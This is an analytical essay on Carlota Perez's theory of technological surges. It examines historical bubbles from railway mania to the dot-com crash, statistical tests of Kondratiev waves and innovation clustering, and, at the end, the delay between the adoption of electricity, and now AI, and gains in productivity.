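| Steam and railways | Railway mania in Britain | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | London-financed building in Argentina, Australia and the United States | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
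| Oil, cars and mass production | The 1920s in the United States | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | Post-war boom |
| Information and telecommunications | Internet mania, then the financial and housing boom of the 2000s | 2000–03, and from 2008 with no end date | Still to come in 2015 |

The fifth revolution has two crashes and an unfinished turning point, so it fits the pattern less neatly than the second revolution does. Perez says the same kind of process recurs in each revolution, but its timing and duration are not regular.

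### Mass production, from the Model T to the microprocessor

Cars and petrol engines existed well before 1908, but cars were expensive and few people thought of them as a mass product. The American banker J. P. Morgan had financed Thomas Edison's early work on electricity in 1878, but Perez recounts that he later turned down Henry Ford because he regarded cars as toys for the rich. By her account, his long success with steel and electricity had made it harder for him to recognise the next opportunity.

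The Model T began the irruption phase. Ford introduced a moving assembly line in 1913 and cut chassis assembly time from more than twelve hours to about an hour and a half. The car's price fell from about $850 at its launch to less than $300 by the mid-1920s. In 1914 Ford more than doubled the average wage in his factories and said his workers would be able to buy his cars. Cheap oil supplied the fuel, and each new road made a car more useful. Carriage makers and horse breeders lost their markets.

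In the 1920s, this growth turned into frenzy. Investors put money into cars, housing, radio, aviation and electricity, and by 1929 there were more than 20 million cars on American roads. Other industries adopted Ford's methods, and large companies copied the chemical company Du Pont, which had organized itself into separate divisions with many layers of management. Wages did not keep pace with what factories could produce, and the richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income. The phase ended with the stock market crash of October 1929.

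American factories sold about 4.5 million cars in 1929 and only 1.1 million in 1932. They could still make cars, and most families still had no refrigerator or washing machine, so neither performance nor adoption had reached a ceiling. Perez explains that mass production needed mass consumption, which the institutions of the 1920s could not provide. The following decades brought official recognition of trade unions, collective bargaining, social security, shorter working hours, and government spending to maintain demand. These gave millions of workers the steady income they needed to buy a house, a car and appliances on credit.

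The United States took until 1943 to complete this turning point. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, suggests that resistance to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal may have prolonged the slump, and that cooperation between government and industry during the Second World War made people accept a larger role for the state. If this is right, the technology and a long depression were not enough to change the country's institutions without the war.

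Perez points out that Keynesian democracies, fascist states and the Soviet Union all used mass production, so the technology did not determine which institutions would replace the old ones. In her account, a techno-economic paradigm limits how a society can organise production efficiently, but leaves it a wide choice in how to govern and who benefits.

The synergy phase followed in the 1940s and 1950s, when builders put up suburbs of standardised houses. Perez calls construction an "induced branch". The industry was old and not especially inventive, but every suburban house created a need for a car and provided somewhere to plug in appliances. Petrochemical companies used cheap oil to make plastics, synthetic fibres, fertilisers and detergents, and farmers bought oil-powered machinery. Holidays later followed the same model, as package tours by charter plane.

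By the 1960s the revolution was maturing. Most American families had a car and the major appliances, and manufacturers moved some production to poorer countries. Productivity growth slowed, and investors who could not find good investments at home lent money to the Third World. Intel announced its microprocessor in 1971, two years before the oil shock of 1973, so the next revolution had already begun when mass production lost its key input, cheap oil. Because of the shock, it is still hard to tell how much of the slowdown in the 1970s came from exhausted technology and how much from expensive oil.

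### Measurement and interpretation

Some parts of this account rest on checkable facts, such as oil and steel prices, car sales and the dates of stock market crashes. Other parts are Perez's interpretation. No statistic shows that plastics and cars belong to the same revolution while electric motors belong to the previous one, or that a paradigm has become common sense. She acknowledges this by calling her model a stylised narrative and a heuristic, meaning an aid to investigation. A review of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* on the economic history site EH.net praised her division into four phases, but warned against firm conclusions when a theory has more free parameters than observations. This is a serious limitation for her model because it covers only five revolutions, each with its own exceptions.

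Perez marked her periods on figures from the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez for the share of American income that goes to the richest tenth. The share was close to half before the crashes of 1929 and 2008, near the end of two installation periods, and about a third during the deployment period of the 1950s and 1960s. The match is striking, but it covers only two surges in one country. The share also stayed high throughout the 1930s and fell abruptly during the Second World War. This agrees with Perez's view that inequality falls only once institutions change, but wartime taxes and wage controls could also have reduced inequality whatever technology was spreading at the time.

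## Financial bubbles and the turning point between installation and deployment

In Perez's account, a bubble is how a market economy pays for new technologies and infrastructure that cautious lenders would refuse to fund. The crash that follows weakens the speculators and gives governments a reason to act. Schumpeter treated reckless banking and speculative manias as avoidable accidents and left them out of his model of innovation, which Perez thinks was a mistake.

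### From idle money to a crash

The sequence starts when investors put idle money from mature industries into new companies. Most of these companies fail, but a few do well enough to attract attention. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and was soon paying its shareholders more than 8% a year, when British government bonds yielded less than 4%.

Other investors want the same return, and the money available grows faster than the supply of good projects. Much of the money goes into infrastructure, because a railway or cable network costs a great deal before it earns anything. Several companies may build the same route, each expecting to win most of the traffic, so they can build too much even if they all forecast the total traffic correctly.

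Share prices then rise faster than earnings. In a standard formula, the price of a share is

$$P=\frac{D}{r-g}$$

where $D$ is next year's dividend, $r$ is the yearly return that investors require and $g$ is the rate at which they expect the dividend to grow. With a dividend of £5, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 3%, the share is worth £100. If investors raise their growth forecast to 5.5%, it is worth £200, although the company earns no more than before. If the dividend later drops to £4 and the growth forecast to 2%, the share is worth £67, two thirds below its peak.

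In a passage from her 2002 book quoted by Stratechery, Perez names two imbalances that make the boom unstable. One is this gap between share prices and real earnings. The other is a shortage of customers, because the boom concentrates income among the rich while companies need a much wider market to produce at full scale.

After the crash, investors can buy the remaining assets cheaply. Suppose a railway line cost £1 million to build and earns £24,000 a year. Its original shareholders receive 2.4%, less than they would get from a government bond. Someone who buys the line for £400,000 receives 6%, and could lower fares a little and still earn a reasonable return.

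### Why established firms would have built less

Perez argues that production capital would not have paid for this installation so early. An established company's machines, skills, suppliers and customers belong to the old way of working, and a new technology makes many of them less valuable. A financier has much less to give up, because he can sell his shares in an old industry if it stops paying and buy others.

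Suppose a railway company earns £40,000 a year from a roundabout route between two towns. A direct line would earn £60,000 a year, but it would take all the traffic from the old route, and interest on the cost of building it would be £30,000 a year. A newcomer who built the line would gain £30,000 a year. The established company would lose £10,000 a year by building it, because it would also give up the £40,000 from its old route, so only the newcomer builds the line.

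But once a newcomer is about to build, the established company will lose its £40,000 whatever it does, so it is better off building the direct line itself and keeping the newcomer out. Speculative money can therefore speed up construction even when established firms do the building.

### British railways in the 1840s

Railway shares doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845. According to *Railway Mania*, an online history of the episode, this was mainly because investors expected a recent rise in railway profits to last. They could also pay for shares in instalments. Someone who had put down £2 on a £20 share doubled his money if the price rose by 10% and lost all of it if the price fell by 10%. Whoever held the share still owed the company the remaining £18.

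Railway share prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, and by the end of the decade they had dropped by about two thirds. Construction continued because companies could demand the remaining instalments from their shareholders. Spending on railways did not peak until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, or roughly 7% of national income. Between 1843 and 1850, the companies raised some £175 million and the network grew from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, although companies abandoned about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorised during the mania.

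The new lines disappointed their investors. Promoters had promised annual revenue of about £2,000 per mile of track, and many investors hoped for £3,000. Most new lines brought in between £1,000 and £1,500, and they had cost more to build than expected. But people did use them, and the number of passengers on British railways rose from about 70 million in 1850 to more than 300 million in 1870. Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies investment manias, describes the episode as an investment disaster that nevertheless gave the country "a nationwide communication network of great utility".

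The railways support Perez's claim that infrastructure can outlast its investors' losses, but they fit her division between financial and production capital less well. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, find that established railways promoted new routes and merged with other companies to defend their positions. These firms were already running trains, which makes them production capital by most definitions, and they helped drive the overbuilding. Perez could reply that they would have built less without the threat from speculative promoters, as in the example of the direct line.

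The investors are also hard to sort into speculators and producers. Campbell and Turner studied investor records in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested substantial amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

Most of the large railway companies survived the crash of the 1840s or merged, and many shareholders kept their shares and accepted lower dividends, so the railways did not pass to an entirely new group of owners. The crash also did not bring speculative finance under control for long. Britain had two other great railway manias, in the 1830s and the 1860s, and the later one ended with the collapse of the finance house Overend, Gurney in 1866, in the middle of what Perez counts as the Victorian boom.

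### Internet and telecom investment around 2000

During the American boom of the late 1990s, investors bought shares in young internet companies, and telecommunications firms borrowed to build networks. Venture capital investment in the United States reached about $105 billion in 2000 and fell to about $20 billion by 2003. The Nasdaq share index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015.

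Telecommunications firms spent more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened their markets to more competition. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year in the late 1990s, but many of the firms relied on a claim that it was doubling every 100 days. Over three years, traffic would grow by a factor of eight at the actual rate and nearly 2,000 at the claimed rate.

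By industry estimates, only a few per cent of long-distance fibre was in use after the crash. This figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost of a fibre route is in digging the trench, and laying 100 strands instead of 20 adds relatively little. Unused fibre also lasts for decades, although the electronic equipment at each end goes out of date much sooner.

After the telecoms boom, some fibre networks changed hands very cheaply. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network of undersea and land cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, then paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, which valued all of its shares at about $400 million. The new owners of such networks did not have to recover the original cost of building them. Within a few years, fibre from the boom was linking data centres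 and carrying online video.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, credits the overbuilding with providing the infrastructure for the next two decades of the internet. That is true of the long-distance routes. But most households got broadband over wires that telephone and cable companies had already installed for other purposes, so the bubble paid for only part of the network.

### When the losses outweigh the benefit

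A railway line that is profitable for its second owner may still not have been worth building. The £1 million line earned £24,000 a year. If the same money could have earned 5% elsewhere, building the line meant giving up £50,000 a year. It was worthwhile for society only if passengers and shippers gained at least £26,000 a year more than they paid. A main line could easily provide that much benefit, but a third line between the same two towns probably could not. The economic historian Mark Casson has estimated that a well-planned British network of about 13,000 miles could have done the work of the 20,000 miles that existed by 1914.

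Building too early is also expensive. At 6% interest, a $10 billion network that lies idle for eight years has cost nearly $16 billion by the time anyone uses it. A company that waited might also have paid less for its equipment. Perez's argument holds only if the benefits of building early outweigh these costs, for example because cheap capacity encourages people to invent uses for it. This may well have happened with online video, but nobody can observe how the internet would have developed with a smaller and later network.

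Some of the money produced very little that lasted. Pets.com, an online pet shop, spent heavily on television advertising and closed in November 2000, nine months after it first sold shares to the public. Later online shops may have learned something from its failure, but such lessons are much harder to value than physical infrastructure such as cable.

The damage also depends on who lent the money. American house prices fell by about 27% between 2006 and 2012, far less than the Nasdaq had fallen. Yet unemployment reached 10%, compared with just over 6% after the dot-com crash. Households had borrowed to buy the houses and banks had invested in the loans, so falling prices threatened the whole financial system. Perez counts the 2008 crisis as the second crash of the information revolution, but the housing boom built little that this revolution needed. A bubble can follow her sequence up to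 the crash without leaving useful infrastructure to offset the losses.

### What governments do at the turning point

In an interview with Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, Perez lists three areas in which governments of the leading countries made major changes before each golden age:

- They gave innovation a direction, using taxes, regulation and public spending to make socially useful investments the most profitable ones. They also made sure the state had the revenue and the competent officials to do this.
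- They regulated monopolies and pushed finance back towards funding production. This required enough agreement among national elites and a stable international order.
- They reversed the rise in inequality through welfare, education, health and infrastructure.

Perez identifies two directions for the post-war boom, suburban housing and the Cold War, in which military orders paid for many of the inventions later used in the information revolution.

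The 1930s are Perez's best example of governments restraining finance. In 1933 the United States separated ordinary banking from investment banking and began to insure deposits, and in 1934 it created a regulator for the stock market. Her account is harder to apply to the British railway crash, because the important reforms of that period look more like a long series of changes than a response to the crash. Britain ended its tariffs on imported grain in 1846 and limited the working hours of women and children in textile mills in 1847, both before the turning point that she dates to 1848–50. Parliament did not make limited liability generally available to companies until 1855, when the Victorian boom was well under way.

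Governments can also direct a technology toward terrible ends. Perez wrote in 2002 that Germany's war economy after 1933 could count as a sort of synergy phase. Thompson takes this to mean that synergy between government and technology need not be good for liberal democracy.

In *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*, Perez (2021) writes that there is "nothing automatic" about golden ages, and that they cannot happen while investors can still make large profits from short-term speculation. This makes her theory more realistic than one in which prosperity always follows a crash, but also harder to refute, because she can attribute a missing golden age to bad policy.

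### Why Perez thinks the golden age is late

Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who met Perez in 2005, has asked her from time to time when the information revolution would enter its deployment period. She still does not think it has, even after two crashes. In 2012 she thought the economy was ready to shift back towards production. By 2025 she was telling Lebdioui that both the installation period and the turning point were the longest on record. The longest previous turning point lasted 14 years, from 1929 to 1943 in the United States, while the current one has lasted 26 years, counting from the dot-com crash.

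Perez blames the response to the crashes. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1% after the dot-com crash and almost to zero after the 2008 crash, when the government also rescued large banks. She calls this "free money to continue the casino". In her 2021 essay she argues that the 2008 crisis was not severe enough to make politicians reshape the real economy, so they saved finance instead.

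The rescues probably helped prevent a depression like that of the 1930s. If Perez is right, they also removed much of the pressure for reform, so a government that handles a crash well may delay the golden age. She does not recommend letting the economy collapse, but her theory gives governments little guidance on how to bring about reform without a collapse.

Perez tried to explain the delay in a June 2022 essay, *A long delayed golden age*. In *Articles and Blogs*, a list on her website, she divides her explanations into three based on the nature of the revolution and three based on its context. The newsletter Just Two Things lists all six in *29 June 2022. Innovation*, a commentary on the essay.

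The first three are that information technology replaces mental work instead of manual work, that the revolution is global and therefore more complex, and that its infrastructure arrived late. The railway age began with a railway, but the American government did not hand the internet to private business until the 1990s, about twenty years after the microprocessor.

The other three are the power of global finance, the age of political leaders, and China. Perez considers finance and China the most important. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) describes a financial system that has separated from the real economy, and concludes that "while the technologies are there, the politics are not." She told Lebdioui that China and the West now compete for each other's markets, so enough new demand can come only from the development of many more countries. In a 2017 discussion, Wladawsky-Berger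 quotes her as saying that longer lives have slowed the handover of power to people who grew up with digital technology.

Each of these is plausible, but six explanations for a single delay are too many to test. The easiest to check is that the infrastructure arrived late. If the revolution began in the mid-1990s instead of 1971, it is only about thirty years old, which is roughly when Perez would expect a turning point. But the dot-com crash would then have come about five years after the start, far too early for the end of an installation period.

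### The case that deployment has already happened

Thompson argues that the information revolution entered its deployment period soon after the dot-com crash. By the time he wrote, more than four billion people had access to the internet. Some of the best investments of the previous fifteen years had been in Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook, which paid for their growth by reinvesting profits from what they sold, as production capital does. Venture capital had become more routine because a new software company could rent computing power and follow a familiar business plan.

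Thompson also thinks government and technology had already reached a kind of synergy, though not the kind Perez hopes for. His examples are Chinese censorship and surveillance, and the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. He even suspects that the revolution has reached maturity, because new products run out of new users within a few years and the large companies earn more than they can easily invest.

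Perez had already disagreed in a 2019 Twitter reply, comparing the present with the 1930s. She wrote that there had been two frenzies and no golden age yet.

Thompson and Perez accept most of the same facts but disagree about what counts as deployment. Thompson has the better case if deployment requires only that the technology has spread widely and that profitable producers finance its growth, but Perez does if it also requires new institutions and a broad rise in living standards. Perez's definition includes both sets of conditions, and in the information revolution only the first seems to have been met.

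Just Two Things gives a good reason not to insist on the second condition. Earlier deployment periods were often harsh. The one based on cotton and canals, from 1797 to 1829, brought wage suppression and unrest, and the one based on steel and electricity brought extreme inequality and violent labour disputes. In both cases, political reform came near the end of the period or just afterwards. Britain widened the right to vote in 1832 and began its Liberal welfare reforms in 1906. By that standard, the post-war boom, with its widely shared gains, was the exception, and a deployment period that mainly benefited shareholders and skilled workers would not be unusual.

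Perez could answer that the earlier booms still extended prosperity to a new group, such as the Victorian urban middle class, and that it is hard to name an equivalent group in rich countries since 2000. The strongest candidates may be in China, where hundreds of millions of people became much better off over the same years. Just Two Things points out that Alibaba and Tencent, founded in 1999 and 1998, grew along with the country's consumer internet, much as Perez's model would predict. Gains like these are easy to miss in a theory that follows each revolution from its core country.

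The two readings also lead to different forecasts. If deployment is nearly over, investors should already be looking for the next revolution. Thompson suggested cryptocurrency, though he said he was not sure his reading was right. Just Two Things predicted a new surge in the late 2020s, probably in biotechnology or materials. If Perez is right, the largest gains from computers and the internet are still to come, but they depend on political decisions that governments have put off since 2000.

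## Whether history shows a recurring pattern

Economists have argued for a century about whether capitalist economies keep repeating the same long pattern. Rosenberg (1994), in *Technological innovation and long waves*, thinks nobody can doubt that growth varies over decades. The dispute is about whether these variations are more than a sum of random events, and whether they recur regularly enough to count as waves. Writers on long waves make three claims, which need different evidence:

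- Major innovations arrive in clusters.
- Output moves in waves of about fifty years, growing faster in one half and more slowly in the other.
- Each technological revolution passes through a boom, a crash and a golden age.

Perez makes the claim about boom, crash and golden age. She also thinks innovations cluster, but she means technologies that depend on one another, such as cars and oil refining, not unrelated inventions that appear in the same decade. She gave up the claim about output when she replaced long waves with great surges.

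### Great surges and Kondratiev waves

A Kondratiev wave consists of an upswing, when output grows unusually fast, and a downswing, when it grows slowly. A great surge starts from a technological breakthrough rather than from an upswing in growth, so a Kondratiev upswing tends to coincide with the deployment of one revolution, and the downswing after it with the installation of the next. The table compares Perez's periods with the average growth of world output that Korotayev and Tsirel (2010) calculated for each Kondratiev phase in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*.

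| Years | Kondratiev phase | World growth (% a year) | Perez's period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876–94 | Downswing | 1.7 | Installation of steel and electricity |
| 1895–1913 | Upswing | 2.6 | Deployment of steel and electricity |
| 1914–46 | Downswing | 1.5 | Installation of mass production, then its turning point |
| 1947–73 | Upswing | 4.8 | Deployment of mass production |
| 1974–91 | Downswing | 3.1 | Installation of information technology |
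| 1992–2007 | Upswing | 3.5 | Installation continues, then the dot-com crash |

The two schemes agree until the last row, where Korotayev and Tsirel see an upswing and Perez sees a bubble and an unfinished turning point. Proving that output does or does not move in fifty-year waves would not settle whether Perez is right.

Output grew faster in the downswing after 1973 than in the upswing before 1914, so a phase is only fast or slow compared with the phases next to it. Korotayev and Tsirel find the same alternation between faster and slower growth with a second set of dates. But economists choose such dates partly by looking for changes in growth, so some alternation is bound to appear.

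### Do innovations cluster?

In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch argued that radical innovations cluster in depressions. He thought that while existing products sell well, businesses ignore untried ideas, turning to them only when profits fall. Perez's account of investors looking for new uses for idle money is similar.

Testing for a recurring pattern requires a dated list of important innovations, and compiling one takes a lot of judgement. In *Long Waves*, a survey of the research, Silverberg (2003) notes that Mensch took his data from a book that was mainly about inventions and did not claim to be a representative sample. Another researcher merged several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared on more than one list.

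A random process also produces clusters. If innovations arrive independently at a constant average rate, their number in each decade follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of $\mu$ per decade, the probability of exactly $k$ is

$$P(k)=\frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If innovations average 10 per decade, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Over 20 decades, the busiest decade will typically have about 16 innovations and the quietest about 5, even if the underlying rate never changes. An economist who picks out the busy periods and then tests whether they were busier than the rest will probably find that they were. Silverberg makes this criticism of earlier studies that divided their data by the supposed dates of long waves.

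Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the Waves*, tried to avoid these problems. They combined earlier lists, counted each innovation once and used its earliest date. They then allowed the average rate to change gradually over time, since a rising rate alone would make later decades look like a cluster. Finally, they compared the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial one, whose variance is larger:

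$$\text{variance}=\mu+\alpha\mu^2$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the extra clustering. With $\mu=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the variance is 20 instead of 10.

The negative binomial model fitted better, so innovations cluster more than they would if they arrived independently. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular interval between clusters, and no sign that many innovations in one year led to more in the following years. They concluded that those who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations had gone beyond the evidence.

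De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, found five regular cycles in innovations between 1764 and 1976, with lengths of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The data span only three and a half repetitions of the longest cycle, and none of the five is close to fifty years.

Neither study tests Perez's version of clustering very well, because both count innovations by the date they first appeared, while her claim is about when related technologies spread. Studies of diffusion support her more. Silverberg reports that large infrastructures, such as transport and energy systems, have often taken about fifty years to spread and have followed one another at similar intervals. Other technologies spread faster and at less regular intervals. *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution* also finds clusters of related technologies spreading together, but without sharp boundaries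 between them. These findings reasonably support the idea that technologies spread in families, but give weaker support to Perez's count of exactly five.

### The search for a fifty-year wave

Kondratiev looked for long waves in 25 series, including prices, wages, interest rates and industrial output. He fitted a trend to a series, subtracted it, and smoothed what was left with a nine-year moving average, as *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023) describes. The smoothed remainder rose and fell about once every fifty years.

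The result depends heavily on the trend. If output speeds up and a straight line serves as the trend, the difference between them will form a long swing, while a more flexible curve will absorb most of it. For English lead production, the trend that Kondratiev used was

$$y=10^{\,0.0278-0.0166x-0.00012x^2}$$

where $x$ is time and $y$ is output. Critics objected that no economic theory justified such elaborate formulas, so nobody could say what the remaining waves were departures from.

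Moving averages can also create waves. Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratiev at a Moscow research institute, proved that averaging a random series can produce a regular-looking cycle. Neighbouring values of a nine-year average share eight of their nine years, so their correlation is 8/9 even if the original numbers are unrelated. If those numbers come from a bell curve, the average rises through its mean once every

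$$\frac{2\pi}{\arccos(8/9)}\approx 13\ \text{years}$$

A single nine-year moving average of pure noise would produce waves much shorter than Kondratiev's. Slutsky's result is a good reason to distrust smoothed data, but it cannot explain the fifty-year wave unless the choice of trend or slow changes in the economy also contributed.

Hecht re-examined Kondratiev's data, along with long series from the Bank of England, using a model that estimates the trend and several cycles together. He again found a cycle of about fifty years. This answers part of the objection about trends, but the model assumes that cycles exist, and estimating a cycle's length is easier than showing that a cycle is needed to explain the data. Much of the evidence also concerns prices, in which many researchers have found long waves before the Second World War. Long waves in output are harder to establish.

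### World output since 1870

Korotayev and Tsirel tested annual growth in world output from 1871 to 2007 with spectral analysis, which divides the variation in a series among cycles of different lengths. In the original data, a cycle of 52 to 53 years accounted for only about 5% of the variation and was not statistically significant. It was still not significant after they smoothed out the two world wars.

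They then replaced every growth rate from 1914 to 1946 with an average. The long cycle now stood out, and together with a 17-year cycle it accounted for about 20% of the variation. They used a test of their own design to estimate that a long cycle this strong would appear by chance about 6–7% of the time. They then counted the 17-year cycle as part of the same wave, because three 17-year cycles fit into one long cycle. This lowered the estimate to 4–5%, just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

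This is weak evidence. The replaced years make up 33 of the 137 in the data and include the Depression, which is central to any theory of long waves. Korotayev and Tsirel had a good reason to replace them, since the wars caused enormous swings in output, but the data no longer show whether a long wave passed through those decades.

The series is also short, with only 2.6 repetitions of a 52-year cycle in 137 years. Spectral analysis can usually separate two cycles only if one completes at least one more repetition than the other, so this record cannot clearly separate a 52-year cycle from one of 40 or 80 years. According to *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves*, some economists question whether long waves exist because there are too few observations for a rigorous spectral test. Earlier data do not help much, because Korotayev and Tsirel could not detect the wave in world output before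 1870, by which time Perez's first two revolutions had already begun.

Other results have not been stable. Korotayev and Tsirel note that the German economic historian Rainer Metz in 1992 reported long waves in production but later renounced the finding. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, conclude that developing countries have replaced the richest countries as the source of the wave. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which each wave starts with new technology in the leading economies.

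The cycle did little to narrow Korotayev and Tsirel's forecast. When they extended it, they got a new peak in world growth in 2018–20, but they also thought that the 2008 crisis might have begun a long downswing, and they could not choose between the two. World output grew by roughly 3% a year in 2018 and 2019, about the same as over the previous seven years, then shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic.

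Silverberg suggests that looking for a fifty-year cycle may be a mistake. Output seems to contain fluctuations of every length, with none dominant, so the longest ones economists find may be the longest their data can show. He also describes a model in which innovations arrive at random and spread as firms invest in new machines. Output in the model has swings of 40 to 60 years but no regular cycle. Technology could therefore cause long booms and slumps even if history has no recurring pattern.

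### Four conditions for a theory

In *Technological Innovation and Long Waves*, Rosenberg and Frischtak (1984) set four conditions that a technological explanation of long waves would have to meet, even if the waves were plainly visible: causality, timing, economy-wide effects and recurrence.

To establish causality, researchers have to show that innovation changes growth, and not only that growth encourages innovation. Silverberg, in work with Doris Lehnert, found some evidence for this. Their measure of innovation had almost no correlation with productivity growth in the same years but predicted it well 20 to 30 years later. Perez also expects a long delay. But researchers who can try many delays on a short series have a good chance of finding one that fits.

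A theory must also explain why invention, investment and diffusion together take about half a century, even though individual technologies spread at very different speeds. Perez's answer is that institutions change slowly. This could explain why surges take decades, but not why they average fifty years instead of thirty or eighty.

The new industries can affect the whole economy only if their growth outweighs the decline of the old ones. Perez points to cheap inputs and infrastructure that almost every industry can use. This is plausible for oil or microchips, but she does not measure how much of an economy's growth comes from them.

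Perez's five technological revolutions form a recurring pattern only if each one helps cause the next. Perez argues that this happens because idle money from maturing industries funds the next revolution. Economists could test this by checking whether radical new firms raise money more easily when returns in established industries fall.

### A defence that gives up the calendar

Francisco Louçã, a Portuguese economist, wrote a history of long waves with Chris Freeman, Perez's former collaborator. In *As Time Went By* (Louçã, 2019), he responds to critics who compare the long wave to the Loch Ness Monster, which may exist but which nobody can find. He argues that their method, spectral analysis, is unsuitable because it looks for regular repetition and assumes that the structure of the economy stays the same, while long waves consist of changes in that structure. In his view, long waves have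 common causes, but "no calendar can predict them" because they arise from unpredictable social conflicts.

This is a fair defence against tests for a fixed period, but the theory still needs to be tested against measurements, because common causes should have common effects. Silverberg believes that innovation drives long fluctuations, but calls turning away from statistical testing a "retreat into metaphysics".

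Louçã accepts that something should be measurable and chooses the rate of profit, but the studies he reviews reach different conclusions about how it changed. Some find a recovery from 1982, and one group uses that recovery to date a new long wave from 1983. The economist Andrew Kliman, however, finds that the return on American corporate investment fell throughout 1948–2007. The studies use different definitions of profit and capital, so whether a new wave has begun can depend on the definitions chosen.

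Louçã thinks it has not. He places the world in the fourth wave's downswing, which began with the recession of 1973–75 and is the longest on record. Like Perez, he blames a mismatch between computer technology and institutions. But he thinks governments have been repairing that mismatch for decades by deregulating finance, privatising public services and making jobs less secure. These changes helped restore profits but did not produce a stable new order. Perez, by contrast, hopes a crash will lead governments to restrain finance.

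### How far the dates can move

Three versions of the theory disagree about the years 1992 to 2007. Korotayev and Tsirel see the upswing of a fifth wave, Louçã the downswing of a fourth, and Perez the installation period and first crash of a fifth revolution. If specialists can't agree on the phase even in hindsight, investors and governments will struggle to identify it as it happens.

Perez has also changed one of her own dates. She dated the start of mass production to the Model T in 1908 in her 2002 book, and to Ford's assembly line in 1913 in her 2024 essay. Both events mattered, but choosing the later one lengthens the shortest interval between revolutions from 33 years to 38 and shortens the longest from 63 to 58. The difference between the two falls from 30 years to 20, so the pattern looks more regular only because the starting event is different.

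Deciding what counts as a revolution leaves even more room for judgment. Perez argues in the same essay that electricity was not a separate revolution because generators and long-distance cables depended on cheap steel. Cars also depended on cheap steel, yet she places them in a new revolution. Her definition does not settle whether electricity qualifies, because cars came with a new key input, oil, and a new infrastructure of roads, but electricity also brought a new source of power and a new network. If electricity were a separate revolution, the number of revolutions, their dates and the average interval between them would all change.

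### What five cases can establish

In Perez's scheme, every revolution has a crash near its middle. By the starting dates she gave in 2002, the turning points began 22, 19, 15, 21 and 29 years after the revolutions did. But crashes are common. Major ones in Britain and the United States include those of 1793, 1825, 1837, 1847, 1857, 1866, 1873, 1890, 1893, 1907, 1929, 2000 and 2008, or about one every 17 years.

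Suppose that crashes came at random at that rate and had nothing to do with technology. The chance that at least one would fall between 15 and 29 years after the start of a given revolution is

$$1-e^{-15/17}\approx 59\%$$

The chance of this happening in all five revolutions is $0.59^5$, or about 7%. If the theory had named a five-year window in advance, a perfect record would have had a probability of about 0.1% and would be far more impressive. The 7% also takes the starting dates as given, and a historian who can move them has a better chance of a match. On the other hand, Perez requires the crash to follow a boom in the new technology, which random crashes would often fail to do.

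Even a perfect record in five cases leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the pattern held in only 55% of revolutions, it would still hold five times in a row about 5% of the time. The cases are also not independent, because each revolution grew out of the previous one. All five crashes had happened before Perez's book appeared, so none tested a prediction. Later evidence is less favourable, because the golden age that should have followed the dot-com crash is late.

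Only a technology that everyone agreed was a revolution could refute Perez's theory. If it spread through the whole economy without a financial bubble, she would be wrong about how revolutions are financed, and if it brought decades of widely shared prosperity while speculative finance remained dominant, she would be wrong about the need for institutional change. At present she could answer the first case by saying that the technology was not a revolution, and the second by saying that the real golden age had not arrived. To make the theory testable, she would have to say in advance which technology is the revolution, when it began, what signs mark each phase, and how long a turning point can last before she would call the theory wrong.

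Supporters can reply that phases do not need fixed lengths, just as people go through childhood and adolescence at different speeds but in the same order. Perez's claims about order are the ones worth testing, and a test for a fifty-year cycle cannot refute them. But an investor can't use the order alone to predict whether a crash is two years away or fifteen.

Another reply is that a scheme can help historians compare cases without predicting anything. Silverberg likens Freeman and Louçã's long waves to the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, which archaeologists use without expecting each age to last equally long. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* argues that giving up long waves would be worthwhile if economists accepted in return that technology develops unevenly. Historians can use Perez's phases in this way to find useful questions about any new technology,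 such as who is paying for the infrastructure and which laws are still designed for the old way of working.

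## How fast AI is being adopted, and why productivity follows later

A technology can spread through an economy for decades before it raises productivity much. Productivity here means output per hour worked or, more broadly, output relative to all the labour and capital used, which is called total factor productivity. By the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little to raise either measure. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) argued that electric power had once been just as slow to raise productivity. This account is now the standard comparison when people ask why AI has so many users but so little effect on economic statistics.

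### Electric motors in steam-age factories

American factories began using electric motors in about 1883. In 1899, motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that most owners at first simply put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the overhead shafts and belts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same.

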